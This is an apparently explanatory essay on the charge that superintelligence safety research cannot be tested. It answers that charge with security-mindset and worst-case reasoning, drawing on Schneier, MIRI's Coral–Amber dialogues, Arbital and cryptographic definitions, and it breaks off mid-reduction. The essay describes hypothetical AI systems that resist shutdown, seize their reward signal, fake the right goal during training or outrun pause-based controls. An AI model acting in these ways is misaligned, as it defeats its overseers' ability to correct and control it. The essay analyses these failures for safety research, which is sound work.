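# Security mindset and worst-case design as an answer to the charge that AI safety research cannot be tested

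## The objection that superintelligence research cannot be tested, and the answer from security

AI safety is research on how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how its developers could prevent it. Part of the field concerns superintelligence, an AI that would exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one. Researchers who study superintelligence work mostly on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its developers or users intend. Some of them expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called that "the most likely outcome" in a September 2026 CNN report, which Scripps News ran as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

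Critics argue that nobody can check claims about a future superintelligence against observation, and that such claims are therefore not science, or not yet. This is the testability objection. One answer comes from computer security and cryptography, where designers guard against attacks that nobody has made so far. Critics have a reply to this answer, and after a long dispute each side knows the other's arguments fairly well.

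### Two forms of the objection

In its simple form, the objection is that there is no superintelligence to experiment on. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the BBC in 2023, in remarks reported by TechSpot, that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In a comment reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that people who debate the safety of such a machine are discussing "the sex of angels" until somebody has a "semi credible design".

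Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, held a more exact version of the same doubt for years. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), given halfway through a year's leave at OpenAI, he said that he had known of the alignment researchers since about 2006 but had kept his distance. In his experience, progress in a science takes either experiments or, failing those, a rigorous mathematical theory, and alignment seemed to have neither. He feared that researchers without either would never learn when they had gone wrong, and would end up working on whatever their most influential colleagues thought important. The slides for his talk *Reform AI Alignment* (2023) state the basic requirement that a researcher have something external that can reveal an error.

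Aaronson's standard is easier to meet than LeCun's image suggests. Quantum theorists prove theorems about large quantum computers that no one has yet managed to build, so the lack of a machine does not by itself rule out research. They can do this because they have a description of the machine exact enough to reason about, which LeCun thinks students of superintelligence lack. Aaronson also thought the situation had changed by the time he spoke, because researchers could try out safety measures on GPT-3, a language model, and DALL-E, an image generator, and see whether they worked. He has since pursued theory too, and in *Theory and AI Alignment* he describes a three-year grant to build a group that looks for uses of theoretical computer science in alignment. Researchers still have only weaker systems to test, and how far those results carry over to a superintelligence is a separate question.

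The subtler form of the objection concerns what the theories predict. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) concede that it is unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems.

This objection predates large language models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, raised it in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), an essay adapted for MIT Technology Review. He asked readers to imagine handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton would see it glow, play music and do sums, but he would not know its limits. He might suppose that it would run forever without a charge, or wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thought that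 people who feared artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that act with broad independence in the world, were in Newton's position. When he questioned their fears, they told him that he did not understand how powerful AGI would be, which he did not consider an argument. If a technology is so far off that nobody knows its limits, he wrote, then "anything one says about it is no longer falsifiable."

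Part of his case is outdated. He wrote that AI had been stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense for at least 50 years, and that a program able to label a photograph of people playing Frisbee had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Current language models answer such questions easily. But the point about Newton does not depend on the state of AI in 2017, and critics still make it. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN in the report that Scripps News carried that scientific claims must be falsifiable so that they do not turn into religious arguments: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them."

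### What falsifiability asks for

The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed it in the 1930s as the mark that separates science from everything else. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, and a single black one refutes it. Popper concluded that scientists never prove a general theory. They expose it to refutation, and a theory belongs to science only if it forbids something that an observer could in principle see. His favourite example was Einstein's prediction that the sun would bend passing starlight by a definite amount, which astronomers could have found to be wrong when they measured it during the eclipse of 1919. He contrasted it with the psychology of Alfred Adler, whose followers could explain a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one by the same feelings of inferiority. (Khlaaf's "prove or disprove" therefore asks for more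 than Popper did.)

An unfalsifiable claim about superintelligence may still be true, because Popper's test sorts claims only by whether observation can bear on them. A claim can also be falsifiable in principle but nearly impossible to check in practice. "Any superintelligence built with present methods will escape its makers' control" would be falsified by a superintelligence built that way that stayed under control. But testing the claim requires building one, and if the claim is right, it will escape control. LeCun's complaint that the machine does not yet exist is therefore, strictly, about practical checking. Barnett and colleagues' charge is closer to Popper's concern, because a theory compatible with every observation anyone could make before the decisive moment cannot help people decide whether to approach that moment.

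Popper also noticed an asymmetry that is important in security. A burglar who breaks a lock confirms the claim "There is a way to break this lock" and refutes the claim "Nobody can break this lock." No finite series of failed attempts can refute the first claim or prove the second.

### Averages, worst cases and adversaries

*The Security Mindset*, a March 2008 essay by the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier, is the standard popular account of how security professionals think. Schneier writes that while engineers consider how to make a thing work, security professionals look for ways someone could make it fail. He recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding no ants, only a card to send to the manufacturer with an address. The friend was surprised that a company would mail ants, but Schneier was more interested that it would send a tube of live ants to any address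 a stranger wrote on the card. Another of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police.

In his plainest example, a student in a computer-security course at the University of Washington collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving the attendant only her last name. She wondered whether anybody could collect a car that way, whereas most customers would just be pleased.

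The dealership's practice looks safe under average-case reasoning but not under worst-case reasoning. Average-case reasoning is about how a system performs in the situations it usually meets. Almost everyone who asks for the Smith car is called Smith and owns it. If 3,000 customers have collected their cars without a theft, and each is an independent draw from the same population, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the rate of theft is below about one in 1,000. In worst-case reasoning, what matters is the most damaging situation possible, however rare it is among ordinary customers. Here, that situation is a thief overhearing a name and using it to take the car on his first attempt.

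Let L(x) be the harm the system does in situation x. An average-case judge looks at the expected value of L(x), with x drawn from everyday use, while a worst-case judge looks at the maximum of L(x) over every x that could occur. The gap between the two numbers is harmless as long as x is picked by chance. But an adversary, someone who deliberately searches for situations in which the system fails, will pick an x near the maximum. The 3,000 uneventful collections are weak evidence about him, because he does not come from the population that produced them.

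"Every x that could occur" needs a limit, or no design would pass. Security engineers set that limit with a threat model, a stated list of what the adversary can do, knows and wants. For the dealership, the adversary might be a person who can walk in and talk, knows one customer's surname and wants a car. Asking for identification is enough to stop that person, but not a thief with a forged licence or a tow truck. A dealer who fears those has to add them to the threat model and pay for more security. Schneier allows that a dealer might choose to leave a hole unfixed, since liability and insurance also affect the decision, but he wants somebody to notice the hole and ask about it.

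In the comments under the essay, one reader protested that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly study "unintelligent failure modes", such as a flood that softens the soil under a building or lightning on a power line, whereas security people study an intelligent opponent who games the system. Enthusiasts for the security mindset tend to skip his concession that natural failures are often far more likely than malicious ones, and that in practice it is often better to listen to the engineer.

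Finding holes is also not enough to make a system secure. According to an entry on the security mindset at LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish, a designer can go on spotting and patching flaws forever, and a secure system needs a positive argument for its security. The entry takes this idea from two 2017 posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would be fatal. LeCun, who is on the opposite side of the dispute, made a similar point in TIME's *Yann LeCun* when criticizing people who say that AI is unsafe. He said that it takes little skill to imagine hundreds of ways a turbojet could blow up, but real talent to design a reliable one.

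### The answer from security, and the rejoinder

The answer to the testability objection comes from security, where a clean record may only mean that no able attacker has tried. A competent bank buys a safe before it is robbed, and cryptographers do not defend a cipher by pointing out that nobody has broken it yet. An AI more capable than its developers, with aims they did not intend, would be an able attacker of whatever controls they had placed on it, and it would look for situations that their tests had missed. Failures seen in weaker systems would then be a poor guide to the failures that matter. On this view, a critic who asks to see the catastrophe before taking the design problem seriously is asking for evidence that the research is meant to prevent. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that, for at least some parts of the design, people will have to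 rely on a theory of cognition that works "on the first high-stakes real-world attempt".

The answer from security rebuts the crude version of the objection, which holds that science should not study a danger nobody has observed. It gives much less support to the claim that the danger is real. Security engineers anticipate new attacks after long experience of old ones. Thieves have stolen cars, and cryptanalysts have broken many ciphers that their inventors trusted. Superintelligence researchers adopt the same habits of thought but have no comparable record of past cases to draw on.

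Critics have two complaints about this answer. The first is that nobody can refute claims made in this style. In the CNN report, Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet, and Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, explained how many steps have to go right to make a virus. Soares replied that he was worried about an AI that could start from almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced. Xing called this kind of appeal "handwaving". As in the example of Newton's iPhone, the believer can answer any obstacle a critic names by supposing that the AI has enough power to get around it. The dealership's threat model can turn out to be wrong because it specifies what the thief can do, whereas "It will be cleverer than you" sets no limit on what the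 adversary can do.

The other complaint is that worst-case reasoning never permits anything. A precaution is worth its cost C if C is smaller than the probability of the disaster, p, times the loss, L. If L is the world's 8.3 billion people, even a one-in-a-million chance comes to 8,300 expected deaths, enough to justify a very expensive precaution against a very doubtful threat. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that almost any cost looks tolerable when weighed against extinction, though the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its likelihood. Threat modelling explores what could happen, but somebody still has to find out how probable it is.

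Nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. The estimates in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) include 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and Yann LeCun's view that it is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who is himself worried, gave 10% to 20% and told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". This wide range suggests that the estimates, both high and low, reflect temperament at least as much as evidence.

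### What the dispute turns on

The answer from security depends largely on whether there is an adversary. Thieves exist whether or not the car dealer thinks about them. With superintelligence, the feared attacker is the product itself, and critics doubt that it would turn on its makers. A threat model that includes a hostile AI among its assumptions therefore assumes the point in dispute. Defenders of worst-case design can answer this objection if they show that their argument doesn't require malice. Optimisation pressure, meaning any systematic search that favours certain outcomes, can also drive a system into rare states in which it fails, and training an AI is a search of that kind.

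Researchers have checked a worst-case claim before the worst case could happen. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. As Homeland Security News Wire recounts, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the air would dissipate it. They found that the reactions could not, and the Trinity test went ahead three years later. The article offers this as a lesson in discipline for people who make alarming claims about AI. The episode also supports those people, since the physicists had no burning atmosphere to experiment on and nobody thought their question unscientific. Their theory of nuclear reactions was good enough to rule out the danger. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* regards a comparable "science of artificial minds"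 as still missing, and the pessimists and LeCun agree on that.

A third issue is whether worst-case claims leave room to act. The dealer can ask for a driving licence and carry on with business because his threat model covers a limited set of threats. If advocates of worst-case design can state limits on what an AI can do, knows and wants, a design can pass and the comparison with security holds. Otherwise, no design will satisfy them.

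It also matters whether failures appear early enough to be corrected. Brooks expected that they would. He wrote in MIT Technology Review that less intelligent and less belligerent machines would come long before any that wanted to be rid of people, that merely grumpy ones would come earlier still, and that society would adjust along the way. LeCun likewise expects AI to become safe as cars and aircraft did, through repeated refinement, with some people hurt but humanity intact. The editors of TIME added a note to his remarks on turbojets, saying that the trial and error that made flying safe killed thousands of passengers. The aviation industry could learn from those crashes because investigators were still alive to study each wreck.

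## The case for designing against the worst case

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the fullest case for worst-case design in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet, asks Coral, a computer security professional, why security should be a subject of its own. Amber says programmers already have to prevent crashes, which are also unexpected.

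### What a billion tests a second would miss

Coral answers with a calculation. Suppose a program takes in one kilobyte of data per session. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2400. Suppose 10^100 of them make the program do something its designer did not intend. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80), but only one in 10^2300 of the possible inputs.

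If the program had received a billion random inputs a second since the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, it would have processed about 4 × 10^26 by now, and the expected number of failures would be less than 10^-2273. In practice, random testing will never find the fault. Someone who understands the program may still find a bad input quickly, because they do not pick inputs at random.

The statistical rule that gave one theft in 1,000 for the car dealership also applies here. After 4 × 10^26 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one random input in 10^26 causes a failure. But there are 10^2400 possible inputs, so his results are compatible with anywhere from zero to about 10^2374 bad ones, and an attacker needs only one.

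*AI safety mindset*, a page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment theory, gives an example of a search succeeding where guessing is hopeless. A program guards a dangerous action with a 20-character password. Its builder has proved mathematically that the program only answers "Yep" or "Nope" and never accepts a wrong password. The computer is in a locked room in a fortress. If the characters are lower-case letters, there are 26^20 possible passwords, about 2 × 10^28, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 600 billion years.

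However, the program compares each guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins with the right letter. The attacker tries all 26 first letters, keeps the one that takes longest to reject and goes on to the second letter. He needs at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses. Even if he has to repeat each one a million times to average out network delays, he makes only 520 million attempts. The builder's proof was correct, but it covered only the content of the answers, and the secret leaked through their timing. Arbital notes that researchers demonstrated a more complicated timing attack on real web servers in 2003.

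The example also shows the limits of cleverness. If the program takes equally long to reject every wrong guess and leaks no other information, even a brilliant attacker has to guess at random. Coral claims only that an intelligent adversary may be able to find the rare bad inputs, and adds that intelligence makes no difference if a system has no such inputs. Search makes a rare failure likely when the failure exists and there are clues that lead to it.

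Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's AI model Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. A great many people use Firefox every day, but everyday browsing had evidently not exposed these flaws. Mozilla has since fixed them, so defenders can benefit from such searches too. Finding no flaws after a hard search is much stronger evidence of security than finding none with random inputs, though it gives little assurance against an attacker who searches better than the tester did.

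Arbital uses logic to contrast cryptography with ordinary engineering. The builder of a bridge needs a design d such that d stands up. The designer of a cipher needs a d such that, for every attack a that opponents can think of, a fails against d. Because the cipher must withstand every such attack, its past survival is only probabilistic evidence that it will survive the next one. Arbital offers this as a metaphor, and it slightly understates the demands on a bridge, which has to stand up in every wind and under every load within some range. But an attacker will choose his attack to suit the design, which the wind does not do.

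### Search without malice

Amber concludes that security is hard because the programmer is up against someone who may be cleverer. Coral calls this almost right: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Optimisation pressure can push a program into strange states that it would almost never reach by accident. Both an attacker and a program that looks for the highest score exert this pressure.

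Nate Soares made the same point in a talk at Google, which he published as *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause*. His concern was that AI systems search through enormous numbers of options, and that an objective often reaches its highest value in extreme cases nobody had pictured. He said he was not warning that the systems might act adversarially.

His example is the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron in the film *Fantasia*. Suppose the broom runs a program that picks whichever action makes a full cauldron most probable. Even after the program estimates that probability at 99.9%, it will use any spare resources to raise it further, for example by fetching more water in case the cauldron leaks. Switching the broom off would make a full cauldron less likely, so a program that models this has an incentive to stop Mickey from doing it, even though nothing in its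 code is about harming him.

Even experts can overlook such extremes when they design an objective. According to Arbital, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested at a conference that an AI with the goal of improving its compression of sensory data would do science and create art. Both activities reveal patterns that make data easier to compress. But the AI could score far higher by building a device that encrypts an endless stream of zeros and then reveals the key, which would let the AI compress a mass of apparently random data to almost nothing. Arbital suggests that Schmidhuber may have been reluctant to look for options that scored higher than the ones he valued himself.

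Critics complain that the threat model behind worst-case design assumes a hostile AI. Defenders answer that it assumes only a powerful search and a gap between what the search selects for and what the designer wanted.

Search also makes small flaws more dangerous. Soares asks his audience to imagine a program with a dozen vulnerabilities, none of which is a real problem in ordinary use. If each one occurs by accident in one session in 1,000, independently of the others, all twelve will occur together in one session in 10^36. An intelligent attacker who has found them can trigger all twelve in the same session, in whatever order does the most damage. Twelve flaws can form about 1.3 billion ordered chains of two or more, and a designer who has only judged each flaw harmless on its own has not considered any of these chains.

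MIRI's dialogue quotes a real case from the blog *Freedom to Tinker*. Companies used to send automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, presumably because they thought any replies would vanish harmlessly. Then somebody registered the domain and received the replies, along with bounced messages that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have avoided this by working out where the replies would go, or, without predicting that, by refusing to use an address they did not control.

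The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole, whether or not anyone can show how to steal data with it. A crash proves that the code does not work the way they thought it did, so they do not know what else it might do.

### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

Yudkowsky thinks people easily mistake half of the security mindset for the whole. In the easier half, which he calls ordinary paranoia, a programmer imagines an attack, perhaps a very ingenious one, blocks it, and then imagines another. Schneier's stories about mailed ants and SmartWater are examples. The harder half is "defending against mistakes in your own assumptions rather than against external adversaries."

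His main illustration is a file of passwords. A computer has to recognise its users' passwords, and an attacker who can read the file where it keeps them can log in as anybody. An ordinary paranoid hides the file in a specially protected part of the disk. This fails if the protection code has a bug, or if there is a way to read the disk without going through that code. Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer must decrypt the file to check a password, so it has to keep the key somewhere, and the attacker may be able to steal that too.

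Amber's instinct is that two thefts are harder than one. Coral asks whether seven keys in seven hiding places would then be practically unbreakable. The thefts are not independent, because someone who has the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can then easily get the remaining keys. If the thefts were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance of success, a thief would get all seven keys once in ten million attempts. But if there is a one-in-100 chance that a way to read the disk exists, the risk is at least one in 100 however many keys the designer adds. Each new hiding place also needs new code, which may contain the bug that lets a thief read the disk.

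The better solution is to store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. When a user types in a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file gets only hashes, which the login page does not accept as passwords. The designer now has to assume that nobody can reverse the hash, rather than that nobody can read the disk. The new assumption is better tested, because many cryptographers have tried to break the standard hash functions, whereas hardly anyone has examined the designer's own code for hiding files.

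Coral still keeps the file hard to read as a second line of defence, though the first is supposed to be enough by itself. The computer also adds a random string, called a "salt", to each password before hashing it. In Arbital's example, the user has chosen the poor password "rainbow" and the salt is "Q4bL". A thief may have a table of hashes for millions of common passwords, but it will not include the hash of "Q4bLrainbow".

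A former security consultant, who posts on LessWrong as daozaich, replied to *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* that the standard way of logging in to websites was horrible even with hashing. The user's browser sends the password itself to the website, which hashes it on arrival, so a fake site or malicious code on the real one can capture it. Cryptographers have protocols that let users prove they know the password without sending it, which removes a further assumption, but daozaich complained that nobody was using them.

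Defending against a list of known attacks also works poorly in practice. In *Security Mindset: Lessons from 20+ years of Software Security Failures Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2022), a professional hired to attack clients' computer systems describes reporting the same flaw to the same organisation every year. The organisation's website would run code that an attacker had typed into a form. Each time, its programmers wrote a more complicated filter to catch the latest attack, and the tester got past it with a new attack. The proper fix was to encode whatever the site displayed, so that browsers would treat it as text. Buffer overflows, in which an attacker's input spills into other parts of memory, disappeared from web applications once programmers no longer managed memory directly. The tester spent years looking for fixes that made a whole class of flaw impossible, and found workable ones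 for roughly 80% of web vulnerabilities.

This experience is less encouraging for AI than it sounds, because the software industry tried many wrong fixes for the form flaw before it understood the right one, and the tester does not expect alignment researchers to get as many real examples to learn from. The tester still thinks long lists of bad cases are worth making, because one of the cases may suggest the general solution.

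John_Maxwell, another reader of the dialogue, doubted that there are two different kinds of thinking. If people either had the ability or lacked it, he would have expected two peaks in the exam scores of a computer security class he had taken, but there was only one. He also thought that most organisations had not reached even ordinary paranoia. One of his employers suffered an attack because an engineer had used the standard print function instead of the safe version, and nobody had searched the code for such mistakes. Removing assumptions is good practice whether or not it takes a rare talent. Yudkowsky warns that many people, possibly including Amber, will prove unable to think in this way, and he calls the skill "not entirely effable". Insisting on the talent weakens his case, because a sceptic cannot check a claim to have it.

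### Writing the assumptions down

Yudkowsky says a system's security rests on a story about why the system is safe. According to the LessWrong entry on the security mindset, a good story has as few assumptions as possible, each of them very certain, and ends in a meaningful guarantee. The number of assumptions matters because the doubts about them add up. If a design depends on ten independent assumptions and its designer is rightly 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With two such assumptions, it is about 90%. Fewer assumptions are not always better, though, since, as Coral says, two true assumptions are better than one false one.

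Coral suggests, without much confidence that it will work, writing the assumptions down in neutral language. This means avoiding words such as "fail", "enough" and "too hard", which refer to what the designer wants. Amber tries "The password is too hard to guess." Coral replaces this with the statements that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. A password with 50 bits of entropy is as hard to guess as a random string of 50 zeros and ones. There are 2^50 such strings, about 1.1 quadrillion, so a trillion guesses have less than a one-in-1,000 chance of success.

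The second statement does not explain what would stop the attacker, so Coral breaks it down again into three statements: the system rejects attempts that come less than a second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at a time. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so 300,000 connections allow about 780 billion guesses in that time, which is less than the trillion.

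A designer can now ask whether he believes each statement. All three assume that the attacker has to use the login page. An attacker who has stolen the hashes and can test a billion guesses a second on his own machine will make his trillion guesses in 17 minutes and try all 2^50 strings in 13 days. For the same reason, daozaich considered any password under 45 bits lost once somebody steals the database, and thought that anyone with under 80 bits should feel uncomfortable.

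The exercise partly answers the testability objection, because a designer who defends a system this way makes specific claims that observation can refute. For passwords, the method produces numbers that anyone can check. Yudkowsky wanted to do the same for AI. He hoped to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with a statement of which regions of the space of possible neural networks a given training method can reach, and why no network in those regions would work out how to kill its programmers. But in 2017 he had only the outline of such an argument. His sample statement refers to a subspace Q with properties P without saying what Q and P are, and he admits that it is not really in neutral language yet.

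### Unknown speeds and approved actions

The newer a system is, the more its designer has to work out alone. In the dialogue's sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Coral says that someone building a very simple internet-connected system may get by with ordinary paranoia, looking up the usual defenses against attackers and using standard software where possible. Building a system so new that its makers have to invent their own best practices is, Coral says, "serious business". An AI that can outthink its makers would be such a system.

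Yudkowsky's clearest example of applying the stricter mindset to AI is about speed. He once discussed with someone how to measure a growing AI's rate of improvement, so that it would not do too much unsupervised thinking if a breakthrough came while it ran overnight. The other person thought it unlikely that an AI would gain power that fast. Yudkowsky replied that it should not be anyone's job to guess, and that people have written the wrong program if it will hurt them when a certain speed of improvement turns out to be possible.

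Suppose an operator checks on the AI once an hour and can press a pause button. This is safe only if the AI cannot become dangerous within an hour, and nobody knows whether it can. Now suppose the program measures its own improvement, pauses after a fixed amount X, and waits for a programmer to approve the gain. It will stop at X whether it gets there in a month or a millisecond, so its designers no longer need to make an assumption about its speed, just as the password designer removed an assumption by using the hash.

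Developers have also taken on new assumptions, that the program measures its improvement correctly and that the pause works. Yudkowsky grants that some other mistake may keep the system from working as intended, but he would rather worry about that than about a system that hurts people even when it works as intended. The exchange is worthwhile if gains in capability are easier to detect than to predict. If developers cannot tell when an AI has acquired a new ability, the program may pass X without pausing. Critics who expect slow progress, like LeCun and Brooks, have little reason to oppose the rule, since a system that improves slowly would seldom trigger it.

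For similar reasons, Yudkowsky prefers a list of approved actions to a list of forbidden ones. If an AI discovers 1,000 new methods overnight, a list of forbidden actions lets it use every method that nobody foresaw, unless the operator notices the problem and says no in time. With a list of approved actions, the AI can't use any of the new methods until the operator approves them.

This makes the AI less useful, because it also has to wait before it can use a good idea that nobody had thought of. The tester whose client kept rewriting its filters notes that the fix for buffer overflows worked by limiting what programmers could do, and doubts that most AI research agendas could work under such limits.

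### The omnipotence test

A designer may be guessing about more than speed. The safety of an AI may also depend on its not knowing some fact or not having some option. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, from 2016, proposes to expose all such guesses by imagining that the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. If its program would then lead to disaster, Yudkowsky regards the program as faulty, because only the AI's ignorance and weakness were preventing harm.

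The test applies even if no one expects an omnipotent AI. Arbital compares it to NASA's attitude to software. If NASA engineers found that a rare alignment of four planets would crash their code and make a rocket's engines explode, they would treat this as a major bug even if the next such alignment were 100 years away, because the crash would mean the program handles some more general case wrongly. An AI can pass the test without using unlimited power well, by detecting that something strange has happened and suspending itself.

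Arbital applies the same standard to what an AI searches for. A search for a way around a safety measure is already a bug, even if the AI's designers are confident that it will find nothing. Soares likewise says that nobody should run code that would try to resist a shutdown, even if they are convinced that the attempt would fail. Both follow from a more general principle that people should never build an AI that is in conflict with them.

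Physical barriers and estimates of the AI's actual abilities are still useful as a second line of defence. Designers might first build an AI that does not want to open unapproved channels to the outside world, then put its hardware in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) in case they got the first part wrong.

The omnipotence test is a thought experiment that works better the more exactly the designer can describe the program. It gives a clear answer for AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general intelligence. AIXI maximises a reward signal, which Hutter imagined its creators would control and use to train it. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. AIXI's formula implies that it will do so as soon as it sees an opportunity. Developers of a large neural network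 have no such formula and cannot work out from the network's weights what it would do with unlimited power. They also cannot run the test as an experiment, because they have no way to give the network unlimited power.

One commenter on the Arbital page had a different reservation. An AI may consist of many subsystems, and the world may contain many AIs, so the commenter asked whether the test requires them all to remain safe if only one becomes omniscient. The commenter thought this ambitious and perhaps unnecessary, since a huge difference in power was unlikely to arise without the AIs that were designing new AIs noticing. Yudkowsky answered that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead of another, and then limit that part or suspend itself. His solution doesn't depend on predicting whether such gaps will arise, but if the commenter's prediction is right, the effort of designing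 for them may be wasted.

### How much of the argument carries over to AI

The one-kilobyte example shows that passing tests is weak evidence of safety when something is searching for failures, but it doesn't show that an advanced AI will search for flaws in its developers' controls. Coral also assumes the figures instead of counting the bad inputs of a real program, so nobody can derive the probability of a disaster from them.

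A comment on Arbital's page about the AI safety mindset distinguishes two easily confused claims. The commenter finds it "intuitive and pretty defensible" to assume that a system built to maximise something may maximise it really well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, may produce a malicious superintelligence. Mickey's broom illustrates the first claim, because Mickey asks for a full cauldron and the broom fills it too thoroughly. In the scenario behind the second claim, developers train a system to pursue one goal but get a system that pursues another, which happened to correlate with the first during training.

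The reply in the same thread is that this second kind of failure happens by default. Natural selection optimised humans for passing on their genes, and they ended up wanting many other things. A sufficiently advanced system with the wrong goal may also deliberately behave as if it had the right one, and its developers would then need something like a cryptographer's caution. The commenter thought most serious people would accept that training can produce the wrong goal, but few would accept that this problem resembles computer security. The tester who wrote the 2022 post believes that securing software is far easier than alignment, but in a comment under the post called alignment "an oblique or orthogonal problem in many ways" and could imagine people solving it before software security.

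Another comment on the Arbital page concerns which defects in AI control proposals to work on first. Some proposals would make AI systems 100 times as expensive to run, so nobody would use them. Others have flaws that are troubling mainly from the point of view of the security mindset. The commenter was working on the first kind of defect and saw MIRI's researchers as most interested in the second. Prioritizing the second kind requires arguing that it will be fatal, or at least that it is much likelier to cause failure or easier to fix. The commenter thought MIRI's arguments for this relied mostly on implausible claims about future progress, especially about a very fast takeoff. The rule about unknown speeds lets a designer avoid guessing how fast AI will improve, but anyone deciding how much effort the rule deserves still has to guess. The commenter preferred to find some approaches that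 might work in practice before subjecting them to the security mindset, and suspected that this would have been the right order in the early days of cryptography too.

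## How worst-case research checks its claims before the system exists

For most of its history, cryptography advanced by trial and error. Someone invented a cipher, someone else broke it, and the inventor patched it or started again. In the early 1980s, cryptographers began to define precisely what makes a cipher secure. Critics could then refute a design with an attack on paper, and designers could sometimes prove that a whole class of attacks would fail, before anyone used the cipher to protect a secret. Scott Aaronson said that researchers need something external that can reveal their errors. Cryptographers get this from counterexamples and proofs, and some alignment researchers are trying to do the same.

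### Security as a game

The usual definition of secure encryption goes back to work by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in 1982. Cryptographers state it as a game between an adversary and a referee:

1. The referee generates two keys, publishes the one that encrypts and keeps the one that decrypts.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m0 and m1, and gives both to the referee.
3. The referee tosses a fair coin, encrypts m0 if it lands heads and m1 if it lands tails, and hands over the result.
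4. The adversary guesses which message it contains.

Someone who guesses blindly is right half the time, so cryptographers measure the adversary's advantage as |Pr[correct] − 1/2|. An adversary who is always wrong also has the full advantage of 1/2, since he could reverse his answers and always be right. The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means his running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length n, and "negligible" means his advantage eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c, as 2^-n does.

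These rules let the adversary know more about the message than real eavesdroppers usually do. He can choose "Hire her" and "Fire her", so that he knows the whole message except for one letter, and he still must not be able to do noticeably better than chance. The definition limits the adversary's computing time and what he gets to see, but not which attacks he can use.

The simplest version of RSA, the public-key system from 1977, fails at once. It encrypts a message m as m^e mod N, where e and N are public, so the same message always gives the same ciphertext. The adversary can therefore encrypt both of his messages himself, compare the results with the ciphertext the referee gave him, and identify the encrypted message every time. This flaw can be found without building or attacking a real system. Mixing fresh randomness into every encryption fixes it by giving each message an enormous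 number of possible ciphertexts.

### Ruling out attacks that nobody has thought of

A single winning adversary refutes a claim of security, but nobody can test every efficient adversary, including those that don't exist yet. Cryptographers therefore use reductions, which show that anyone who could win the game could also solve a problem cryptographers believe is hard.

Suppose two people share a short random key k. A program G, called a generator, stretches k into a long string of bits, and the sender flips each bit of the message where G(k) has a one. We assume that no efficient program can tell G(k) from a truly random string. Now suppose an adversary can win the game for a single message with probability 1/2 + ε.

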